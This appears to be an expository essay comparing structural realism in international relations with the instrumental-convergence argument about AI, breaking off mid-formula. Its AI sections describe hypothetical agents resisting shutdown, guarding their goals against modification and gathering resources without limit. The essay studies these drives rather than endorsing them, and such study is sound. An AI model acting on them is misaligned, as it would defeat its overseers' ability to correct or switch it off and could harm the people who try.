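# Structural Realism and Instrumental Convergence: Predicting Conflict from Structure Rather than Intent

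## The two arguments and the terms they use

Structural realism, or neorealism, is a theory of international relations which holds that recurring patterns among states, above all war, result from the way states are arranged and not from the character of their leaders or governments. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the theory its standard form in his 1979 book, *Theory of International Politics*. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that artificial agents with very different aims will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the case for it in 2007 and 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in 2012.

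Structural realism and instrumental convergence come from separate fields, but both predict conflict among actors who bear each other no ill will. Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, argues that states are usually suspicious and often hostile even though their nature may not incline them that way, and that a state of war would exist even if all of them wanted only their own safety. John Mearsheimer, a University of Chicago political scientist who draws harsher conclusions than Waltz, calls this result "genuinely tragic" because nobody designed or intended it (quoted in Mujaddid 2009). Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that AI systems with harmless goals will not necessarily be harmless. Hendrycks discusses the two ideas together in his 2025 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which includes a long note on structural realism in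 its chapter on the safety of single AI systems.

### Each argument in brief

A state may be content with its borders and wish its neighbours well. But no world government will defend it if a neighbour attacks, and it cannot be certain what its neighbours intend now, let alone in ten years, so it prudently arms itself. The neighbours cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence, so they arm too. All of them end up less safe, and a crisis can lead to a war that none of them intended.

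Political scientists call the middle of this story the security dilemma. The steps one actor takes to be safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. In Waltz's phrase, "the source of one's own comfort is the source of another's worry". The argument is still in use. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, describes great-power competition as endemic to the modern system of states, and the magazine India's World quotes the article's central line, "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete".

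Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot, which he describes most fully in a later piece, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). Its designers give it one goal, to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Extra computing power would improve its play and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get both. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid robbing a bank or killing someone who tries to unplug it. Unless its designers build in such a reason, it will harm people to win more games, even though it has no hostility toward them.

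Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the self-protection half of the argument to a single conditional about chess and being turned off. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood it and explained it to friends, while members of some lecture audiences stood up red-faced and shouted.

### Units, structure and anarchy

The first argument depends on three terms from Waltz's theory. A unit is one of the actors in a system, such as a state among states or an AI agent among other agents. Waltz treats each state as a single actor that wants at least to survive. He deliberately leaves out its other traits, such as whether it is a democracy, what its people believe and how it runs its economy. Tribes, petty principalities, empires, nations and street gangs have all fought wars, so he doubts that the internal makeup of any one kind of actor can explain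 war in general.

Structure is how the units are arranged: whether anyone rules over them, and how capabilities are distributed among them. Nobody has ruled over the great powers in the period realists study, so for Waltz the structure of world politics changes when the number of great powers changes. It changed between 1914, when Europe had several, and the Cold War, when there were two. Waltz compares his theory to economists' theory of markets, which can predict much about how firms will respond to competition without a theory of each firm. He hopes to do the same for states.

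Anarchy is the absence of any authority above the units that can enforce agreements or protect them. An anarchic system can still be orderly. Two well-armed neighbours who have kept the peace for a century still live in anarchy if neither has anyone to appeal to when the other breaks it. Hendrycks describes a state that dials 911 and finds nobody on the other end. Waltz focuses on the uncertainty this creates. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Relevance of Realism* reports his view, after the Cold War, that without an outside authority no state can be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy, even if every state became a democracy.

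### Goals and rational choice

The AI argument starts from an agent's goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to a final goal. People who save for a house, for example, usually want the money instrumentally. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) chooses deliberately odd final goals, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the decimal places of pi, and making as many paperclips as possible, to make the point that an artificial agent need not share any human final goals. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

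"Wanting" implies little about psychology here. Omohundro calls the shared instrumental goals "drives", by which he means tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. He notes that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, but nobody has a drive to do it.

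What ties the goal to the behaviour is a theory of rational choice that Omohundro takes from economics. Suppose an agent can give every possible outcome a number, its utility, that measures how much it values that outcome. Each action makes some outcomes more likely and others less. The expected utility of an action is the value of each outcome weighted by its probability, added up:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

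Here $a$ is an action, $o$ is a possible outcome, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and $U(o)$ is the outcome's utility. A rational agent, in this sense, picks the action with the highest expected utility.

For example, suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it will go on to win, and a roboticist is coming to unplug and scrap it. If it lets her, it wins no more games, so its expected utility is 0. If it fights her with, say, a 30 per cent chance of succeeding and winning 10,000 more games, its expected utility is 3,000. Injuring her doesn't change its utility, so it fights. The exact figures hardly matter, since any chance of winning more games gives a higher expected utility than certainly winning none.

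Two changes would make the robot stand still. The designers could alter its utility function, for instance by subtracting 5,000 for injuring anyone. If the fight is sure to injure her, its value falls to minus 2,000, and the robot does better to let her pass. Alternatively, the circumstances could change while the utility function stayed the same. If the roboticist only means to switch the robot off for the night, and it would miss ten games, then letting her do so is worth 9,990, while a fight that the robot will probably lose is worth 3,000. The first change is to the agent's own utility function, $U$, and the second is to $P$, which depends on the world around the agent and in particular on what other actors will do.

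### Three explanations of a hostile act

A state might send troops to seize a mountain pass from its neighbour for any of three reasons. Its rulers may want to harm the neighbour, because they hate it or enjoy domination. Their goals may make harm useful, as when they want the silver beyond the pass and the neighbour is in the way, though they would have been just as glad to find silver at home. Or their situation may make harm useful. They may not care about the silver or enjoy the fighting, but an enemy army could come through the pass one day, and nobody else would stop it.

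Realists have long disagreed about what causes conflict. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the generation before Waltz, named two roots: the desire for scarce goods and the desire for power, or *animus dominandi*. Waltz complains that Morgenthau kept turning to the lust for power even when discussing scarcity. Waltz grants that some states may want power for its own sake, but he argues that a theory of war need not assume this, because anarchy is enough to make frightened states compete.

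Changing one condition at a time helps distinguish the explanations. If a strong and trustworthy neutral force holds the pass, the frightened state no longer has a reason to take it. The state that wants silver still does, though taking the pass becomes harder. If that state finds silver at home, it loses interest in the pass, but the frightened state is as frightened as before. Neither change would have much effect on rulers who simply hate their neighbours.

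In the formula, an actor that wants harm has a utility function that counts harm as a gain. When an actor's goals make harm useful, harm itself has little or no weight, and the actor does it because it leads to something that does. When the situation makes harm useful, the explanation lies in the probabilities. The actor expects to lose something it values unless it acts first, and in a calmer situation it would leave others alone, even with the same values.

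Real cases mix goals and situations as causes of conflict. For example, the chess robot fights the roboticist partly because of its goal, since an agent indifferent to future chess would not fight, and partly because of its situation, since she is about to scrap it. Its raid on the bank is a purer case of conflict caused by its goal, because nobody there threatens the robot and the bank has money that would help it play chess.

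"Structure rather than intent" can therefore mean two things. For realists, structure is the arrangement of the units, and the phrase means that almost any state in a given position would behave much like the others. In arguments about AI, the phrase often refers to a general fact about goals, which is that nearly all of them are easier to reach with more matter, energy, time and computing power. This second sense doesn't require any other units. Bostrom applies his thesis to a singleton, a single agent that has no significant rivals and can settle world affairs alone, and argues that under an extremely wide range of final goals it would have reason to gather resources without limit. Waltz's states, by contrast, compete because there are others to fear and nobody above them to turn to.

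Both arguments leave out intent only in the sense of ill will, a final goal of hurting someone. The actions are still deliberate, since the robot intends to block the plug and the state intends to take the pass.

The difference matters because it determines what one would try to change. Omohundro, in the piece on universal drives, recommends that designers build systems with cooperative goals and that societies subject machines to laws and enforcement like those that usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm.

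### Four claims that run together

Both literatures use "power" freely. In general it is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Realists mean mainly material capabilities, such as armies and the wealth that pays for them, compared with those of rivals; writers on AI usually have resources, money and freedom from interference in mind. With either meaning, the step from "power" to "conflict" is easy to take too fast, because four separate claims lie along the way:

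1. Power is useful to the actor.
2. The actor will seek power.
3. The actor will seek as much power as it can.
4. The actor will come into conflict with others.

Each claim in this chain requires more than the previous one establishes. The following sections trace how far along the chain each argument gets.

Hendrycks points out that if power is the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, then it is useful almost by definition. He is more interested in whether it is rational to seek power.

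Seeking power has drawbacks. In Hendrycks's example, someone could avoid traffic by becoming president of the United States and traveling by motorcade, but staying off the road at rush hour is a better way. A household robot that has to fetch milk quickly would be better able to do so with more money and intelligence, but the milk would be late by the time it acquired them. Others may also retaliate against an actor that seeks power. To get from the first claim to the second, one has to show that the gains outweigh the drawbacks for the actor in question. Bostrom includes a similar condition, noting that acquiring resources may often not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to get or use them.

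"As much as it can" is a stronger claim again, and realists disagree about it. Defensive realists hold that anarchy usually rewards states for seeking enough power to be safe and punishes those that seek much more. Waltz is a defensive realist. He argues that a state with too little power may invite attack, while one with too much may lead others to arm and join forces against it. Offensive realists hold that anarchy rewards great powers for gaining as much as they can at acceptable cost. Sempa (2002), reviewing Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, reports Mearsheimer's position that a great power stops wanting more only once it dominates the whole globe, which none has ever done. The matching question for an AI system is whether it would ever stop seeking resources. Bostrom suggests that even a system with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips might not stop, since an agent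 that maximises expected utility could go on spending resources to recheck that there really were 32.

Finally, conflict requires at least two parties, and an actor can want a great deal without fighting anyone for it. Omohundro's list of ways a system might get resources that others hold starts with trade, followed by manipulation, theft, domination and murder. Which of these an agent picks depends on what it would have to give up and on what the other side can do in response. "Conflict" can also mean anything from rivalry to bloodshed. Waltz separates the two when he says that hot wars originate in cold wars and that cold wars originate in anarchy. His theory is meant to explain why war keeps recurring, while the outbreak of any particular war depends on the situations and characters involved.

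## How structural realism derives competition from anarchy

Waltz arrived at anarchy as an explanation for war by ruling out the alternatives. In his first book, *Man, the State, and War* (1959), he sorted the causes of war proposed by philosophers and statesmen into three "images". The first is human nature, the second is the internal character of states, and the third is the system that states form together, in which nobody can stop one state from attacking another.

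Waltz objected to explaining war by human nature, because human nature stays the same while war comes and goes. If it caused the war of 1914, it also caused the peace of 1910. The character of states does vary, but a peaceful state may still have to fight if its neighbour is not peaceful, or if it wrongly fears that its neighbour is not. To show how the system itself could produce conflict, Waltz borrowed a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Five hungry men agree to trap a stag, a fifth of which would satisfy each of them. When a hare big enough to feed one man comes within reach, one of the five grabs it and lets the stag escape. He wishes the others no harm. The other four can't solve the problem by resolving to be more loyal, because a man who keeps the bargain risks someone else going after the next hare and leaving him with nothing.

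In 1959 Waltz called anarchy a permissive cause of war, meaning that wars happen because nothing prevents them. He looked to human nature and the character of states to explain why one government attacks another. Twenty years later he gave anarchy a larger role. Clarkson (2025), in *The Rousseauian roots of neorealism*, observes that the later Waltz treats structure as a cause in its own right, able to "shape and shove" the states within it.

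### Structure and how it acts on states

Waltz (1979) defines structure by its ordering principle, which is either anarchy or hierarchy, the functions that the units perform, and the distribution of capabilities. Functions matter inside a country, where courts, army and treasury do different jobs and rely on one another. Waltz argues that functions don't distinguish one state from another, because every state has to tax, police and defend itself, however badly it does so. That leaves the distribution of capabilities as the only element that varies.

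Waltz held to this definition even after the arrival of nuclear weapons. Writing after the Cold War, he called them the greatest change at the level of the units in modern history, and perhaps in all of history, but he denied that they had altered the structure, since each state still had to look after its own security.

In Waltz's account, the structure of the international system affects governments indirectly, through socialisation and competitive selection. Through socialisation, states that deal with each other regularly influence one another to behave more alike. Waltz's example is the early Soviet government, which preached world revolution and flouted diplomatic custom but within a few years was negotiating much as other governments did. He grants that rulers who expect to remake the world sometimes come to power, but says that most of them "quickly change their ways".

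Under competitive selection, states whose policies work gain ground on states whose policies fail, and the rest copy the winners. The political scientist Rendall (2022) gives nationalism as an example in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*. Nationalism helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe, and Germany later copied it and eclipsed France.

Rendall traces the idea to economists of the mid-twentieth century, who faced growing evidence that managers did not calculate how to maximize profit. Armen Alchian and Stephen Enke replied that managers did not have to, as long as firms that happened to do profitable things outlasted the others. Enke compared the surviving firms to houseflies that find themselves in a warm house on a cold night, with no more foresight than the flies dying outside. Waltz's states need no foresight either, since a state may prosper from a sound policy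 it adopted out of habit or luck. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, quotes Waltz's statement that his theory "requires no assumptions of rationality".

### What Waltz's states want

In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz assumes that states want to survive but lets their other aims vary endlessly, from being left alone to conquering the world. He names only two conditions for balance-of-power politics, an anarchic order and units that wish to survive.

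Waltz's text does not support the claim, common in summaries of structural realism, that anarchy makes states pursue power whatever their goals, though the claim does fit Mearsheimer. Gowan, in *A Calculus of Power*, a review of Mearsheimer's work, attributes to the whole neorealist school the postulate that anarchy forces states to struggle for supremacy over each other, but he adds that Mearsheimer breaks with Waltz in crucial ways. Poulshock (2019), in *The Foundations of Political Realism*, writes that realists see agents in anarchy as "compelled to pursue power" for the sake of security.

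In Waltz's theory, states with different aims still produce the same outcome, a balance of power. Suppose that one state in a region wants to conquer the rest, two want to trade and two want to be left alone. As the would-be conqueror grows, the other four have to arm or find allies to survive, and the result is a balance that none of the five was aiming at. States form balances, Waltz writes, "whether or not they wish to". These four states gain some power in the process, but only as much as their position requires. He writes that states' first concern is "not to maximize power" but to keep their place in the system, and he advises them to seek an "appropriate" amount. He therefore claims that states will seek some power, but denies that they generally do well to seek as much as they can.

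Poulshock's own model makes a useful contrast, because he has to put the wish for power in by hand. He gives each agent a strength, $s$, and defines the agent's utility as

$$u_i = \frac{s_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j} s_j^{2}}, \qquad \alpha > 2$$

The top of the fraction rewards an agent for its own strength. The bottom adds up the squared strengths of all agents, so strong rivals lower its utility. With two agents of strength 1, each has a utility of 1/2. If one of them falls to half its strength, the other's utility rises to 1/1.25, or 0.8, though its own strength has not changed. Poulshock's agents gain from a rival's ruin by definition, not because of anarchy, much like the rulers who seize a mountain pass because they hate their neighbour. Waltz's traders have nothing like this in their utility functions and would be perfectly happy next to a strong and trustworthy neighbour.

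### Mearsheimer's five assumptions

Mearsheimer set out his version in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), which the political scientist Glenn Snyder, in *Mearsheimer's World*, praised as a "major theoretical advance" while taking issue with its pessimism. Mearsheimer builds it on five assumptions, which the political scientist Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, reproduces before attacking three of them:

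1. Anarchy: there is no government over governments.
2. Offensive capability: every great power has some means of hurting the others.
3. Uncertainty: no state can be sure what others intend to do with those means.
4. Survival: great powers want above all to keep their territory and their political autonomy, because they can pursue no other goal without them.
5. Rationality: great powers understand their surroundings, consider how others will react, and think about the long term as well as the short.

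Only survival is a goal, and a fairly harmless one. The other four describe the circumstances of states or their competence.

Great powers can hurt one another, so each is a possible danger to the rest. No state can read another's intentions well enough to dismiss the danger, and a state that guesses wrong has no higher authority to turn to. A state that wants to survive will therefore provide for its own defence. Waltz would accept each step of this argument.

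Mearsheimer argues that a state's safety depends on its strength relative to its rivals, so a rational state will want to gain on them and will worry when they gain on it. It can't tell how big a lead is enough, since rivals may grow and friendly governments may turn hostile. A hegemon, a state that dominates all the others in its system, has no other state to fear. Mearsheimer concludes that hegemony is the best guarantee of survival, and that great powers will expand towards it unless something stops them. Global hegemony is out of reach because no state can project force across all the oceans at once. A great power therefore aims to dominate its own region and hopes that no other state dominates a different one.

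The weak point is the move from wanting hegemony to trying for it. Slenzok, following the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner, points out that a state can be right to think it would be safest as a hegemon and still be wrong to make the attempt. Let $s$ be a state's chance of surviving if it holds its position, $q$ the chance that a bid for hegemony succeeds, $h$ its chance of surviving as a hegemon, and $f$ its chance of surviving a failed bid. A state that cares only about survival should make the bid if

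$$q\,h + (1-q)\,f > s$$

Slenzok counts five bids for regional hegemony in Mearsheimer's history. Napoleonic France, Germany (twice) and Japan failed, while the United States succeeded in the Western Hemisphere against unusually weak neighbours. If $q$, the chance that a bid succeeds, is 1/5 and a hegemon is perfectly safe, a state with a 90 per cent chance of surviving at home should try only if its chance of surviving a failed bid is above 87.5 per cent, almost as high as if it had never fought.

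Five cases are too few to estimate $q$, and a government deciding in 1914 could not know how the war would end. Rendall reports that Mearsheimer regards even the German and Japanese attempts of the 1930s and 1940s as rational gambles at the time, given how much security regional hegemony would have brought. Rendall calls this "preposterous" in Hitler's case. Whether such a bid is rational depends on the values of $q$, $f$ and $s$, and the five assumptions don't specify any of them. Slenzok thinks Mearsheimer's case ultimately depends on treating national survival as an absolute goal, but a bid can be a bad choice even under the inequality, which counts only survival.

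### Where Mearsheimer and Waltz part

Mearsheimer and Waltz start from nearly the same assumptions. Both assume that states exist in anarchy, seek to survive, can hurt each other, and cannot be sure of each other's plans. Mearsheimer also assumes that states are rational, whereas Waltz admitted at a 2008 conference in his honour at Aberystwyth that he disliked the word. Several critics whom Slenzok cites say that Mearsheimer assumes nothing beyond what Waltz does, and so find it odd that the two reach opposite conclusions.

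Mearsheimer argues that a clever state in Waltz's world would foresee the opposition that too much power provokes and know that wars of conquest are seldom worthwhile, so it would concentrate on keeping the power it has. If great powers almost always behaved this way, there would be little conflict. In Waltz's theory, conflict comes from states that behave foolishly, often because a powerful interest group or an ill-advised leader has captured their foreign policy, and the system punishes them for it. In Mearsheimer's theory, states can start wars for sound strategic reasons. He cites the three wars that Bismarck launched between 1864 and 1870, which turned Prussia into a much stronger Germany. Nationalism was a large part of Bismarck's motive, but the wars also made strategic sense. Mearsheimer notes that Waltz admired Bismarck too, but for his work after 1870 to preserve the European balance.

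Mearsheimer uses this to challenge Waltz's claim that his theory explains international outcomes and leaves the behaviour of particular states to a separate theory of foreign policy. Great powers largely produce those outcomes, so Mearsheimer asks how a theorist who can't say what they will do can say what will result. Waltz answers by comparing the international system to a market, where firms that misjudge lose business. The strength of this answer depends on how severely the system punishes mistakes.

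"Little conflict" is Mearsheimer's phrase for Waltz's baseline, and Mearsheimer holds a rival theory. Waltz expected a state of war even among security-seekers, meaning that war is always possible, whether or not anyone is fighting. On either reading, anarchy leads prudent states to watch one another and keep some arms, and much more than that requires either a reckless state or a favourable opportunity for conquest.

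### Taking the premises away

If states had no means of attacking each other, uncertainty about their intentions would be harmless. Geography and nationalism sometimes create conditions close to this. Mearsheimer explains the peace between Britain and the United States around 1900 by the width of the Atlantic, and the present peace between the United States and Canada by nationalism, which makes a population hard to conquer and hold. The premise that states can attack each other also assumes that they are in contact. Clarkson notes that in Rousseau's original state of nature, people might meet no more than twice in their lives, so nobody's strength could matter to anyone else until floods and earthquakes drove them closer together.

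Anarchy is also necessary, because a state with a trustworthy protector would not need to know what its neighbour is planning. But Alexander Wendt, the leading constructivist, argued in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992) that anarchy does not produce competition by itself. He imagines two parties who meet for the first time with no authority above them. One makes a gesture, the other interprets it and responds, and over time they learn what to expect from each other. They become enemies if they threaten each other and friends if they show restraint. Wendt doubts that we would assume from the outset that visitors from another planet meant to attack. He also notes that American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, though both are close to the United States. On this account, self-help is a habit that states have learned and might unlearn.

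Realists reply that trusting an enemy is a worse mistake than distrusting a friend, because the first may destroy a state while the second wastes money. They add that friendship can lapse, so a state has to plan for the government its neighbour will have in twenty years. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that anarchy alone produces competition. Mearsheimer doesn't claim that it does, and he grants that none of his five assumptions, including anarchy, dictates aggression without the others. His disagreement with Wendt is over whether states can ever learn enough about each other to relax. The peaceful Canadian border doesn't settle this, since both men have an explanation for it.

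That makes the argument depend on uncertainty. In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), Randall Schweller criticizes the derivation on different grounds. He argues that states seeking only their own survival would have no reason to feel threatened by one another, just as nobody would worry about security in a world that had never known crime. For states to be afraid, some must be predators that want more than they have, and these predators start the competition. Waltz and his followers had tacitly assumed that such states did not exist.

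The realist can answer this with a small calculation. Suppose arms cost a state 1 unit, and an attack on it while unarmed would do 100 units of damage. If arms would prevent the attack, they are worth buying whenever the chance of facing a predator is above 1 per cent. Mearsheimer therefore doesn't need any actual predators, only states that suspect, even faintly, that there may be some. But if predators were impossible, or everyone knew there were none, the chance would be zero and the arms would be a waste. Schweller is right that fear has to come from somewhere, and a rational state's estimate presumably comes from a history in which some states did attack out of greed. His objection is weaker against Waltz than against a theory in which every state seeks only security, because the range of aims Waltz allows already includes conquest. It does mean that Waltz's theory depends partly on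 the variety of states' goals, even though he leaves those goals out of the explanation.

Clarkson analyzes uncertainty further and argues that anarchy, the ability to harm and the wish to survive lead to competition only if the units also think about the future. Rousseau's first humans had no language and lived in the present. They feared an attacker in front of them but had nothing to be anxious about once he had gone. It made sense to store provisions for two, and to wonder who might come for them, only once people could picture themselves next year. In the calculation above, a creature that lives in the present counts only an attack already under way, so it never arms in advance.

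To realists this is more an amendment than a refutation. Dale Copeland and Sebastian Rosato already write about "the problem of the future", and Clarkson credits Rosato with the most consistent account of it. Rosato gives practical reasons why states struggle to know each other's intentions. Only a handful of officials know what a state means to do, the evidence that reaches outsiders is usually ambiguous, and governments sometimes lie. Future intentions are even harder to know because they do not exist yet, and even a correct forecast may become outdated when circumstances change. A realist can add that every state employs people to worry about the next decade, so the premise holds everywhere. But the premise is still a fact about the states themselves, so a purely structural theory has to assume it.

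Clarkson also points out an apparent contradiction in Mearsheimer, who claims both that states cannot know each other's intentions and that anarchy forces them all to have hostile ones. If the second claim were true, states would know that the others' intentions were hostile. Mearsheimer could soften it by saying that anarchy gives every great power a reason to exploit an opening but doesn't determine whether a given government will do so. States would then remain uncertain about each other's intentions, but the theory's prediction would be weaker.

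The premise that states put survival first has exceptions. Rendall's example is Melos, a small island that defied Athens in the Peloponnesian War when submission would have saved it. Melos is an anomaly for Mearsheimer, who expects states to act rationally for their own safety. Waltz can explain it because he never claimed that all states are prudent, only that imprudent ones tend to suffer, as the Melians did when Athens destroyed them. Competitive selection gives Waltz a reason for the survival premise that Mearsheimer lacks.

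Rendall doubts that selection favors the trait Waltz needs. Many foreign policies are compatible with survival, and states now seldom die. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all dropped out of great-power competition and still exist. Remaining a great power is hard, and Waltz replies to such doubts that the fittest states "more often rise to the top". Rendall thinks this is a good reply, but he points out that it changes the meaning of "fit" from having traits that help a state survive to having traits that help it lead. These traits can differ, just as corner shops outnumber Walmarts while the large chains shape the market.

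If selection determines which states lead, it favours those that act as though they wanted as much influence as possible, even if no one in them has that aim. Rendall quotes the economist Joseph Schumpeter on the seventh-century Arab warrior who, if asked, would have said that he fought because God willed it. Such beliefs can help a state become a leading power, and leading powers then shape how other states behave. In democracies, domestic politics counteracts the pressure to expand because voters tend to value security and remove leaders who risk it. Rendall therefore expects this pressure to dominate mainly in authoritarian great powers.

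Without the rationality premise, Mearsheimer's argument fails, because it depends on states working out that hegemony is safest. Waltz's still works, because selection can replace calculation. But Rendall's version of selection leads to a conclusion close to Mearsheimer's, that great powers expand well beyond what their safety requires, without assuming that states are fearful or have good judgement.

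### Whether realism needs a view of human nature

Neorealists usually say that they don't need a theory of human nature. Waltz, for example, set aside Morgenthau's idea that people lust for power. Clarkson replies that any theory of what states do must assume something about the people who run them. He thinks neorealists have misidentified their intellectual ancestor.

Structural realism is commonly compared to the theory of Thomas Hobbes, and the resemblance is real. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Waltz* describes Hobbes and Waltz as theorists who draw far-reaching conclusions from "a very spare set of premises". Hobbes's people want to preserve themselves, are unsure of each other's motives and depend on how others behave, all of which would fit on Mearsheimer's list. But Hobbes also held that people invade one another for glory, and Waltz objected that such motives would keep them at war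 even if their situation gave them no reason to fight. Rousseau had made the same objection. If mutual hatred were part of our constitution, he wrote, a man would grieve at the birth of his own children, and on finding another man asleep his first impulse would be to kill him. People are violent in some settings and gentle in others, so a fixed nature cannot be the whole cause.

Clarkson reads neorealism as a Rousseauian theory, optimistic about human nature but pessimistic about the conditions people face. Mearsheimer calls himself a Hobbesian, but he denies that humans are naturally aggressive, and he treats Hitler as an exception because his motives were malign. The distinction matters in practice because a government that believes its rivals are greedy will meet force with force, while one that believes they are frightened has reason to try reassurance first.

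Structural realism needs only fairly modest assumptions about human nature. It assumes that people want to survive and plan ahead, which is true of the people in nearly all governments. It does not need Rousseau's further claim that people are naturally good. If Hobbes were right that people also fight for glory, anarchy would still frighten states into competing, and glory would be a second reason for the same wars. The structural argument would be weakened if human nature were so aggressive that the setting made no difference, but a century of peace between two armed neighbours is enough to cast doubt on that.

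Mearsheimer has recently shifted some of his explanation of war away from anarchy. In *War and International Politics*, he attributes the dominance of war in international life mainly to the nature of politics, which he calls "a fundamentally conflictual enterprise". If politics is conflictual everywhere, it is conflictual inside states too, where courts and police usually keep quarrels from turning into wars. Anarchy would then explain why nobody stops the fighting between states, which is close to the permissive role that Waltz gave it in 1959.

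## How instrumental convergence derives resource-seeking from goals

Realists start with the situation that states share, and then have to decide how much to assume about what states want. Omohundro and Bostrom start with one agent that has some final goal, ask what would help it reach that goal, and bring in other actors late or not at all.

### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have certain drives, or default tendencies. The first is self-improvement. A system that improves itself will tend to spell out its goals as a utility function and to choose more as an economist's rational agent would. It will then protect the utility function from modification, and its way of measuring utility from corruption. He then lists the drives to protect itself from harm, to acquire resources and to use them efficiently.

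Self-improvement comes first because it explains why real machines might follow the expected-utility formula even if their designers did not build it in. Omohundro reasons that a system can do better by its own standards by correcting any irrationality, so systems that can redesign themselves will move towards rational choice. Bostrom is less sure. An agent with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities can lose money to a bookie who offers it a series of bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. But an agent that never meets such a bookie, or that refuses to bet, loses little by staying inconsistent and avoids the effort of correcting its beliefs.

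If the formula does apply, the chess robot illustrates why a system would seek resources. Omohundro adds that speed matters, because a system that gets resources early can use them for longer and keep others from using them. He therefore expects systems to explore and to try to be first wherever they go. Some of this is harmless. The chess robot could improve its search algorithm, which would take effort once and help in every later game, and nobody else would lose by it.

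Omohundro also describes cases in which circumstances override a drive. The robot would normally resist a programmer who wanted it to play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. But a system that had become very poor might accept payment to change its goals and promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather give up some of its original goals than be destroyed. Even in his account, then, a system's behaviour depends partly on its power relative to others, though he says little about who those others are.

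### Bostrom's thesis and the singleton

Bostrom describes three ways to predict the behaviour of a machine far more intelligent than humans. If its designers succeeded in giving it a goal, one can predict that it will pursue that goal. If they copied it from a human brain, it may have kept human motives. If neither applies, one can look for means that would serve almost any goal. He needs this last method because he also holds the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, one cannot infer whether a machine is kind from how intelligent it is.

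Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it puts no value on its own existence. The argument is weaker for shorter-term goals. An agent whose only task is to translate one letter by noon has little reason to keep existing after that, except perhaps to check its work. The argument also depends on what counts as the agent. Software can copy itself or move to another machine, so no single copy needs to survive, and Bostrom thinks that for such agents keeping the same final goal is more fundamental than survival. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not neglecting the means to any goal it has.

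Bostrom thinks a machine with no social rivals would still have reason to acquire far more than the computing power needed to run its own mind, even though people pile up wealth largely for social reasons, such as status and influence. A mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including more computers, backup systems and defences. It would also make resources much easier to acquire. Whoever could build one self-reproducing spacecraft could, with a single launch, collect resources across a large part of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use them to compute better ways to arrange the planet and to build stronger defences around it. Each extra star would add less than the last, but it would still be worth having if getting it took almost no effort.

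That conclusion is about a singleton. Bostrom thinks his caveat about agents that cannot easily get resources may also cover agents competing with others of similar power. If rivals have already claimed everything within reach, for example, a latecomer has nowhere to expand. For a superintelligence that cannot rule out powerful rivals, he writes, strategic considerations complicate the argument "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend" and may be important qualifications to it. In a footnote, he adds that a singleton would lack some familiar reasons for developing technology, such as arms races.

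*Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, illustrates the thesis with drivers, who have many destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel. The comparison helps explain why agents with different goals would seek some of the same resources. It doesn't explain why they would keep acquiring more, since drivers leave once the tank is full. That conclusion depends on Bostrom's further argument about falling costs.

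### Settling or waiting

A small example shows how one can predict an agent's choice without knowing its goal. Suppose the agent can *settle*, which leads to outcome A, or *wait*, which lets it choose later among B, C and D. Suppose also that each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. The agent should settle if its favourite is A and wait if it is B, C or D. Waiting is therefore best for three quarters of random goals, although none of those goals is to keep options open.

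If A is "the roboticist switches the agent off", three quarters of random goals favour resisting her. If the agent needs more money to do B, C or D, three quarters favour getting the money. The example assumes that the agent loses nothing by waiting and knows exactly where each action leads, and the number of outcomes, four, is a modelling choice. The theorems on power-seeking keep the basic idea and relax some of these assumptions.

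### What the theorems prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe divided into regions and an agent that can act in all of them. Some actions consume resources and others yield them. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it puts on the final state of each region, and it picks the available strategy with the highest utility. They ask whether the agent will leave alone a region it doesn't care about, such as the one where people live.

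The answer turns on what they call a cheap lunch. This is a course of action that may tie up resources for a time but has no lasting cost, as when solar panels pay back the energy that went into making them. Extra resources can only widen the agent's choices. So if the region offers a cheap lunch, and the proceeds would let the agent do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal strategy draws resources from the region. This remains true if the agent cares about the region a little. Let $u$ be the best it can do elsewhere without the region's resources, $v$ what it can achieve elsewhere with them, and $\Delta$ the most that the region's own state can matter to it. Every optimal strategy then takes from the region if

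$$v > u + \Delta$$

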